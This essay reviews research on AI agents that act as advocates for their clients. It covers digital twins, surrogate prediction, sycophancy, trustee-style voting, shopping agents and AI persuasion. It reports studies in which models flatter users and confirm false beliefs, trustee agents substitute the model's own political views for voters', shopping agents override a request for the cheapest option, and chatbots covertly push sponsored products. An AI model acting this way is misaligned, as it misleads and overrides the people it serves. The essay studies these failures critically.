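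Park's results and these conflict less than they seem to. The model recovered about a quarter of what was stable and specific to the person on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than a hundredth on 29 questions about other things. The General Social Survey asks many questions about social and political attitudes, and Park's interviews covered similar topics. A model probably does well when the record contains something related to the question, though Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the information needed for the other 29 questions or the model failed to use it. If so, long conversations about Maya's brother would help an advocate predict what she will do about him, but would be little help in predicting which flat she will like.

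A low average error can hide weak prediction of individuals and larger errors for some groups. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that many models' predictions stayed close to what people in general would answer, and that only some models showed clear signs of predicting individuals, and only on some traits. Peng's twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or political views far from the centre. Park's richer records reduced the accuracy gaps by education and income to about the size of the differences in how consistently people repeated their own answers. This is a good reason to collect more than a questionnaire from people who are poorly represented in the model's training data.

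### Written instructions and past choices

An advocate can learn from what its client says or does. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two sources in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. Later they chose from 13 similar new pairs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these later choices, one from the earlier choices and the other from the instructions. A choice made by the person or by an AI could determine a cash bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

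The copy with the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%. With no information about the person, the AI predicted 65%. Past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for 27% (the shares are rounded). Some of this split is probably luck, because a method counted as better if it got just one more of the 13 choices right.

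The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, a second copy of Claude that read only those instructions predicted 73% of the new choices. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as people's own and referred to expected value much more often. Seeing two well-chosen past choices helped the AI as much as reading the person's own instructions. These results fit Krier's remark that people reveal some of their knowledge only by choosing, though here an AI could write most of it down afterwards.

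Ellis and Huang also asked each person which copy should choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate copy, which is not reliably better than chance. Krier relies on people leaving agents that serve them badly, and this result suggests that people may not notice when an agent does so. But the participants had to choose before either copy had made a prediction for them, and the difference between the copies was small. People might do better after a month of seeing an advocate's mistakes.

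When the models had both instructions and past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to the way the two companies train their models. Ben says he ought to run but spends his evenings watching television, so this difference could determine whether his advocate gives more weight to what he says or what he does. The lottery experiment can't show which model would be right about him. Ellis and Huang note that people's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes their words differ from their actions.

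### Agents in policy discussions

Predicting a client's opinion is only part of representing them, since an advocate also has to argue for it. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues had 746 people help to divide budgets among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. Each person tried three arrangements, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

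- They spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents.
- An agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in such a discussion.
- A single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget without any discussion.

On a scale from 1 to 10, people's average satisfaction was 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single AI.

The study measured faithfulness by asking people whether their agent had represented their opinions accurately and said only things they would have said. They generally agreed that it had, though one complained that the agent was "steamrolled". These answers are encouraging for an agent that acts as a delegate, but they can't be compared with the percentages from the twin studies, because this study didn't check predictions against people's actual answers. People may also approve of a good argument that they would never have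 made themselves.

Anthis and colleagues separately measured the similarity between two budgets by subtracting half the sum of their differences from 100. If a client wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90. In one set of 6,000 discussions, the average similarity between a client's budget and the group's was 75, compared with 69 for groups in which the client had no agent. The agents therefore pulled the results towards their clients, but all of these clients were simulated by language models. The figures measure an agent's influence over a group and do not show how well it would understand a human client. Agents had more influence when their clients told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative, neither of which depends on understanding the client better.

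How accurately people thought the agent had represented them explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves. They seem to have wanted more than accuracy, and may have valued taking part, which would fit the argument that a good life has to be one the person leads. Low and Duys also accept that predicting what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for them.

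People also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of this may only be the inconsistency to expect when anyone answers twice. But an agent that faithfully defends what its client said in the interview may be defending an opinion the client would have dropped during the discussion.

### Predicting what a patient would want

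Doctors and relatives have long had to predict the choices of patients who can't speak for themselves. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors in many countries ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to decide as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this the "Counterfactual question": what would the patient have chosen in these circumstances if they had the capacity to choose? Answering it takes only a short extrapolation, which restores the patient's ability to decide and adds the facts of the illness but changes nothing else about them.

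*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, most of them life-threatening, and surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law.

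Discussing treatment beforehand didn't reliably help either, although the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and a 1997 study in which hearing the patient talk about their values helped surrogates.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios it covered, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The surrogates had known the patient for years, but they did not do measurably better than a guess about what most Americans want. Similarly, the digital twins had hundreds of answers to draw on but did little better than the average.

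*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on a study of imagined strokes. In one scenario, 200 patients could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and surrogates predicted their choices correctly in 96% of cases. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting that everyone wanted it would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it, and these are the patients who most need somebody to know them well.

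A language model might predict a patient's choices better if it learned from the patient's own messages, writing and medical records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed such a system in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that, as of April 2026, they were still working on a prototype and had not formally tested one.

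*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) comes closest to a test, though it used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland rather than their private writing. Its best accuracy was 70.6%, which the paper describes as at least equal to typical estimates for human surrogates. The comparison is weak because those estimates come from other studies with different questions. Shalowitz's surrogates were 68% accurate on one set of scenarios and 78% accurate on a second set, just because the second set was easier.

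Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version is unnecessary if the patient's messages contain evidence of what they wanted, because doctors and relatives can read the messages themselves. If the messages contain no such evidence, the model can only predict what similar people want, but its predictions will still sound as though they were based on the patient. The second concern is serious, given how closely the digital twins followed the average. The first is less convincing, because the evidence may be scattered across 20,000 messages, none of which mentions treatment, and a model could find the relevant ones for the family to read. Marchegiani's objection is then a good reason to have the model show its evidence along with its prediction.

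None of these studies could check the prediction that matters, which is about a patient who has actually lost capacity, because that patient can't confirm it. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who recovers may not give the answer they would have given before, because the illness may have changed them, which is Paul's problem of transformative experience. Preferences also change in patients who keep their capacity. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions with what they say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. This would be a closer test, but it still wouldn't check predictions about what patients want during the illness itself.

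### When the right answer counts as an error

In all of these tests, a system scores well by matching what the person said or did. Suppose a researcher asks two systems about Ann and her glass of bleach. One correctly predicts that she will drink it. The other answers that she would want tap water if she knew what was in the glass, and the researcher marks this as an error. A system could get a perfect score without working out what anyone would want if their false beliefs were corrected.

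In Peng's studies, digital twins often acted as better-informed and more rational versions of the people they represented. They answered factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes, and their answers more often suggested a good feel for numbers. Some of these "errors" may have been accidental predictions of what people would think if they knew more. For example, a person who learned how hidden fees work might come to agree with their twin.

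But the twins were also more willing than the people they simulated to accept hiring by algorithm, and thought online advertising less intrusive on their privacy. These might be the views people would hold if they were better informed, or the language model's own tendencies. The second explanation looks more likely, because the twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave with no information about the person than to the person's own answers. To test the two explanations, researchers would have to inform the people and ask them again.

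Better prediction would not settle this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even to a perfect predictor. In the lottery experiment, people whose choices followed the pattern in Allais's puzzle were harder to predict. A system that learned to predict them perfectly would reproduce that pattern even if they would abandon it on reflection, as Savage did.

Accurate prediction is still useful to an advocate. If the advocate knows how Maya usually replies to her landlord, it can draft a reply that needs little correction. If she suddenly asks it to sell her flat by Friday, it can recognise that this is unlike her and ask why. It can be wrong fairly often here, as long as she sees the draft or answers the question.

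Extrapolating what a person would want if she were better informed requires knowing more about her than predicting her present choices does, because any errors in the model of her present views carry over. Suppose the advocate knows Maya's age, education and politics but has missed most of what is particular to her. If it adds information and better reasoning to that model, the result will be an informed version of a typical 35-year-old lawyer. That is enough to keep her away from bleach, which nearly all informed people avoid, but its advice on whether to leave the law would be based on what that typical lawyer would want rather than on what Maya would want.

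## What happens when long-term interests are put above present wishes

An advocate that knew Maya well would still have to decide which of her wishes to serve when they conflict. Late at night she may want another hour of videos, and the next morning she may wish she had gone to bed. An advocate that follows her requests will do her little harm if such conflicts are rare or small, but if they are common, there is a case for a trustee that uses its own judgement. Researchers have measured these conflicts in several ways, and some have tried using AI systems as trustees.

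### What people click on and what they plan

Many social media companies choose what to show by predicting what each user will respond to. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked whether this gave 806 Twitter users what they said they wanted. For each person, they collected the ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see others like it.

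Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets lower than the recent ones, by 0.18. This gap is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, people would still rate a political tweet chosen by the algorithm above a recent one about 45% of the time. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so at least for politics, the feed that kept people on the site was not quite the one they said they wanted.

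That doesn't mean an advocate should simply go by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by readers' stated wishes, the new selection was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Saying yes or no to a tweet is more deliberate than clicking on it, but it still expresses a momentary preference.

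People who restrict their own future choices provide stronger evidence. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use it to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. In this group, 89% set limits without being paid to, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks.

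Some participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than other people, which suggests that some of the use was habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. They assume that the plan a person makes in advance is what they really want, and that any use beyond it is a lapse. That assumption is more plausible here than in most cases, because people chose the limits themselves and would pay to keep them.

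The average of 48 minutes a day would be a poor guide to any one person. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An advocate that cut everyone's use by the average would take at least 38 minutes too many from people in the first group and leave people in the second with at least 52 minutes they would rather not spend.

It is also less clear that using the apps less made people better off. People earning the bonus scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an overall measure of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. The effects on happiness and life satisfaction were too small to distinguish from chance. A desire theorist could still count the experiment as a success, but a hedonist would want more evidence.

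The time limits worked without any AI that knew what was good for people, which supports letting people judge that for themselves. But *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the original article on the experiment, also reports that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. An advocate could help by telling Ben that he had watched television for longer than he planned on 20 of the last 30 evenings, and asking whether he wanted a limit.

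### Why approval is a poor guide

An advocate would do much of its work by talking to its client, and what people like to hear from an AI isn't always what helps them. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them more than it should. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

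In one experiment that Cheng and colleagues first reported in 2025, 800 people talked to an AI about a real quarrel from their past. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the AI's replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

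Some participants may have been in the right, since nobody else had judged these quarrels. In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had already judged them to be in the wrong. The effects on their judgement were larger.

People also tend to choose the sycophantic version when they can compare it with others. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When they had to pick one to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the one that agreed. Those who picked it were more likely than the other participants to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

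Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom talked to an AI about every other day. Those with the agreeable version were less satisfied afterward with their contact with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, and they saw other people just as much and felt no worse in general. Feeling understood may also be good in itself, so we can't conclude that everyone who chose the agreeable version chose badly.

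People may dislike the way an AI disagrees with them more than the disagreement itself. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. A version told to put accuracy first still ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

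Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one, and found the accurate version less respectful than any of the others. But its instructions had changed its tone as well as its willingness to disagree. The ratings also came from discussions of opinion, where nobody measured accuracy. The ordinary version scored as well as the sycophantic ones, so people don't seem to want as much agreement as possible. If tone explains most of the gap, an advocate could keep Maya's approval while telling her she was wrong, provided it did so kindly.

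Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might disempower the user. By this they meant leading someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In another set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average.

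Ratings were lower when something had visibly gone wrong. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and regretted it. One cluster of these conversations included remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations in which people had acted against their values in this way got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But people who had come to believe something false with Claude's encouragement, such as a conspiracy theory, still gave more thumbs-up than average.

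An advocate that learned from ratings like these might therefore learn not to write Maya's messages to her brother for her, but keep confirming her false beliefs about him. The comparison is limited because Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply. It still gives a designer good reason not to treat a client's approval as proof that the advocate is serving them.

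Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores replies during training in place of human raters. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and picked the ones that this model scored highest. The rate of disempowering replies changed little, so the training signal neither strongly rewarded the problem nor corrected it.

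*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, lists outcomes that ratings from a single session often miss, including less regret, steady progress towards a person's goals and more accurate beliefs. Any of these may appear only days or weeks later. An advocate that worked for someone for years could observe them, but it would still be hard to tell how much its advice had contributed.

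### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that AI could help people whose choices go against their own interests. His "choice engines" would recommend products or plans after correcting for information the consumer lacks and for biases such as giving too little weight to the future. He is especially interested in internalities, the costs that people impose on their own future selves.

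For example, a shopper is about to buy a fridge for £300 that uses £100 of electricity a year. Another fridge costs £450 and uses £60 a year. Over ten years the first costs £1,300 and the second £1,050. A choice engine would recommend the second and show the calculation, but the shopper could still buy the first.

Sunstein wants people to keep that freedom, because they care about different things and the engine may lack information about what a particular person cares about. He also worries that companies could build choice engines that exploit people's ignorance and biases instead of correcting them. The AI might also have its own biases, some like ours and some that nobody has anticipated.

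The case for a choice engine is strong for buying a fridge, because the shopper already wants to save money and anyone can check the calculation. It is much weaker when people disagree about what the long-term benefit is, as they would about whether Maya should have a child. An AI that overrode her present wishes on that question would need some idea of a good life, possibly its own.

### Voting for 100 imaginary people

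Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They used GPT-4o to write biographies for 100 fictional voters who differed in age, income, race, religion and party. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller model from each company then voted on American policies on behalf of each voter, once as a delegate and once as a trustee.

As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it gave two sets of scores from 0 to 100, one for how good it would be for the person if the proposal passed and one for how good it would be if it failed. The vote went to the option with the higher total, which depended on how much the future counted. In one version, the model scored the short term and the long term, and the total was

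total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the short term. In the other version, the model scored six five-year periods, u₀ to u₅, and the total was

total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

In the second formula, a high α gives more weight to the long term. If α is 1, all thirty years count equally. If it is 0.5, the last five years count only about 3% as much as the first five.

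One of the voters was Maria, a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare because she believes in individual responsibility and private provision. Acting as her trustee, it scored the proposal at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term if it passed, and at 75 and 50 if it failed. The first formula then gives these results:

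| Weight of the short term (α) | Total if it passes | Total if it fails | Trustee's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58 | 70 | No |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | No (a tie counts as no) |
| 0.2 | 67 | 55 | Yes |

Maria's vote changes once her long-term interests get more than half the weight. Somebody has to choose that weight, and her biography doesn't indicate what she would choose.

Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every proposal, with no voter in mind. They then counted how often the votes matched it. On ten contested subjects, such as the minimum wage and abortion, a trustee that gave most weight to the long term matched the model's own view much more often than a delegate did:

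| Model | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% among the voters to 92% among the trustees. In a real referendum, trustees like these would turn a fairly close result into a landslide, even though no voter had changed their mind.

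Experts largely agree on five other subjects, including vaccination and carbon emissions, and on these the trustee votes mostly moved towards the expert view. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its trustee votes on genetically modified food and tariffs depended heavily on how the proposal was worded.

Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off here, in which a trustee makes better-informed decisions where there is expert knowledge and more biased ones where there isn't. But a trustee that simply moved towards the model's own view would also have produced both results, because the models already agreed with the experts on almost every subject with an expert consensus. The test had hardly any subjects on which the models disagreed with the experts, so it can't do much to separate the two explanations.

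The models' own views were not always coherent. Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage, lowering it, and keeping it where it was. When a trustee drifts towards its own view, that view may sometimes just be a result of how the question was worded.

The change from delegate to trustee affected some voters far more than others. For Republicans, agreement with the models' own views on contested subjects rose from 19% to 62%, while for Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. Such a trustee would reverse at least two in five of a Republican's votes on these subjects.

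Some of this happened because the trustee scored how far a proposal would benefit the voter, while people often vote for what they think is right, whether or not they gain from it. Maria's belief in individual responsibility may be a moral conviction rather than a mistaken forecast about her medical bills. Parfit had a good reason to leave wishes about other people out of an account of what makes one's own life go well, but an advocate that votes for someone or gives away their money has to consider those wishes.

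The voters were imaginary, which is a serious limitation. No real person could say whether the delegate had understood them or the trustee had served them well, and GPT-4o's portrayal of a Republican may be something of a caricature. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones may be better at keeping their own views out of such judgements, but greater ability alone may not be enough, since the two larger models in this test moved further towards their own views than the two smaller ones.

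The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If a million people used the same model as a trustee, its errors would push their votes, and perhaps their savings and careers, the same way. A million human trustees would have different prejudices, so many of their mistakes would cancel out.

### An agent that knows what its client can afford

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports about 325,000 trials in which 13 newer models acted as personal shopping agents, spending a client's money. The clients were 32 imaginary people, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agent had to recommend five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. In most trials it could look up Alex's profile or read Alex's email.

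Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to the richer clients in every area that gave usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap. On average across several kinds of request, the flights it recommended to a rich Alex cost $198 more than those it recommended to a poor one, and the insurance cost $284 a month more. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance.

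That isn't necessarily a fault. A rich traveller may well prefer a direct flight and a better seat, and a good human assistant might make the same guess. That guess is harder to defend when Alex asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 for rich clients and $128 for poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Even the $336 may overstate the harm. It is an average over five recommendations, so the cheapest flight, at $91, could have been one of them. But the agents rarely said they had considered anything besides price, and someone in Alex's position who trusted the list would not know to look further.

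Priyanshu and colleagues write that the agents had prompts to act in the user's best interest, but elsewhere they call the instructions neutral, so it isn't entirely clear what the agents were told. If the prompt mentioned Alex's best interest, an agent could have counted a comfortable seat as part of it, and would then have been acting as a trustee when it overruled Alex's request. If the prompt was neutral, the agent overruled the request without anyone asking it to consider Alex's interests.

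The agents relied mainly on financial information. When the researchers hid it, the gap almost disappeared. Hiding Alex's job instead did not help, and it raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the agent then relied more on what it knew about Alex's finances. An agent could also work out Alex's wealth from the inbox. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model that can open only a few emails chooses the financial ones first and forms a one-sided picture.

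This is slightly encouraging for the idea of an advocate that knows its client well, because more information made the agent less inclined to treat Alex as just a rich person. Stating a maximum price helped more, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the more capable models. An agent asked for the "cheapest" option can still consider what Alex can comfortably afford, but a limit like "under $200" leaves no room for that. Maya could set the same kind of limit when her advocate books a flight, but she can't put a number on how patient it should be with her brother.

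### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism and asks it to lean towards a person's autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only that person.

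The 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, were closer to the idea of a delegate. Under these rules, a model could say briefly and respectfully that a request seemed to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, but it should respect the user's decision once they had understood the concern. OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter people or steer them towards an agenda of the model's own.

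Both companies leave the final decision to the user in ordinary cases, so neither set of rules describes a trustee like the one that voted for Maria. The rules differ in what the model has to know about the user. OpenAI's rule refers to goals the user already has, which a model can often learn by asking. Anthropic's rule about reliance refers to what the user would endorse on reflection, which is an extrapolated preference, though usually one close to what the user wants now.

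If Maya asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at the firm, the two rules give much the same result. The model can remind her that she was hoping to become a partner, and it should write the letter if she still wants it. The case is harder if she asks every evening what to say to her brother. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude has to judge whether she would be glad, on reflection, to depend on it for this. Her approval of each draft would be weak evidence that she would, because Sharma and colleagues found that people often rate such help highly unless they have already come to regret it.

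## How an extrapolation could be checked

Maya's approval can't show that her advocate understands her, so a designer needs another way to check. A weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather. An advocate's report that a fully informed Maya would turn down the partnership can't be checked this way, because that Maya will never exist. The nearest real person is Maya after she has learned some of the relevant facts, but by then she will also be older and will have spent a lot of time talking to the advocate.

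She could check the advocate's reasoning instead, as a teacher can check a pupil's proof without already knowing the answer. That works only at what Yudkowsky calls short distance. At longer distances, she would first have to learn a great deal, probably from the AI whose conclusion she was trying to check, and she might never be able to follow the reasoning.

Even if the person follows the advocate's explanation and agrees, the advocate may have talked her into it. Her agreement is good evidence only if she would usually reject a wrong conclusion. Suppose 70% of the advocate's conclusions are right, and she accepts 90% of the right ones after hearing its explanation. If she accepts only 20% of the wrong ones, her agreement raises the chance that a conclusion is right from 70% to 91%. If the advocate is so persuasive that she also accepts 80% of the wrong ones, her agreement raises the chance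 only to 72%.

### How easily an AI can win agreement

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had cash bonuses and about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

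This advantage seems to come from the amount of information an AI can deliver. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. A designer could make an advocate less persuasive by limiting how much it writes, but the restricted AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

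Persuasiveness is a problem partly because it can also help false conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of the model without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. About nine in ten of the theories were false, but people thought the AI made stronger arguments when it argued for them than when it argued against.

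The truth had some advantage. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points and lowered it about as well as before. This is a strong reason to require an advocate to tell the truth, though the advocate could still mislead Maya by choosing which true things to tell her.

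People can also keep approving of a choice after learning that an AI steered them to it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to pick an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22% picked a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61% did, and fewer than one in four of these people noticed any bias.

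Everyone could then keep their book or take $1 instead. People who talked to the promoting chatbot kept their books about as often as those who used the search page. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points, so most people who had wanted their book still did. But many of them would have picked a different book without the chatbot, and might have been just as content with it. Their satisfaction therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot found a preference they already had or gave them a new one.

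Ordinary use gives an AI fewer chances to persuade. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the person's position moved opinions about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

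The covert version had little effect, largely because it had so few chances to mention basic income. Forty per cent of its users never saw it do so. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented social media favourably, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the shift was 0.10.

An advocate would have many chances to influence Maya, since she would consult it about her career because she wanted its opinion. She may hold firmer views about her own life than most people hold about basic income, so we can't infer from these figures how far it would change her mind. But they suggest that a designer should worry most about the conversation in which the advocate explains its conclusion and asks whether she agrees.

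### When people help to build their agent

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by having Maya help build the advocate and correct its picture of her from the start. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain, using questions about household energy. Each person filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used it to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with those of an agent based on it. If the answers differed too much, Fell used the person's comments to update the description and ran the test again.

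Afterwards, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when Fell had people and agents respond separately to a new set of scenarios, the pairs ranged from almost complete disagreement to full agreement. People sometimes chose "neither" when asked whether they supported a proposal, but the agents never did. On a plan to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the plan and the person opposed it.

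Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine". People had mainly seen their agents answer questions where they could correct a bad answer until it improved. A description that would fit many people can also feel personal, and people tend to value what they have helped to make. Most Habermolt users never revised what their agents had said, but these participants corrected theirs and may have trusted them more as a result.

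The evidence for this explanation is weak. The study had 12 people and no comparison group that had received a ready-made agent, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. People's own answers to unfamiliar questions about energy may also change from week to week, so some of the mismatch may not be due to errors by the agents.

Such an agent would be hard to score even with a larger sample, as one exchange shows. A participant liked the idea of tying cheaper energy for poor households to the time of day they used it. The agent pointed out that these households might find it hard to change their habits. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". By Yudkowsky's standard, this could be a successful short extrapolation, since the participant readily agreed on hearing the reason. But the participant may equally have adopted the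 more generous answer because it sounded better.

### Sealed predictions

One way to keep the advocate's persuasion out of the result is to have it predict what Maya will choose once she knows certain facts, without letting it talk to her about them:

1. The advocate writes down its prediction, and someone else keeps it from Maya.
2. An independent source, such as a lawyer from another firm, gives her the facts.
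3. She makes her choice, and the person holding the prediction compares the two.

Sealing the prediction prevents it from influencing her. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI predicted which of two options people would take. Some participants said that the prediction had made no difference to them, one because "my mind was made up even before talking to the AI". They may have been right, but people do not always know what influenced them, and a sealed prediction removes the need to ask. The independent source in step 2 matters just as much, because an advocate that chose the wording could make its own predictions come true.

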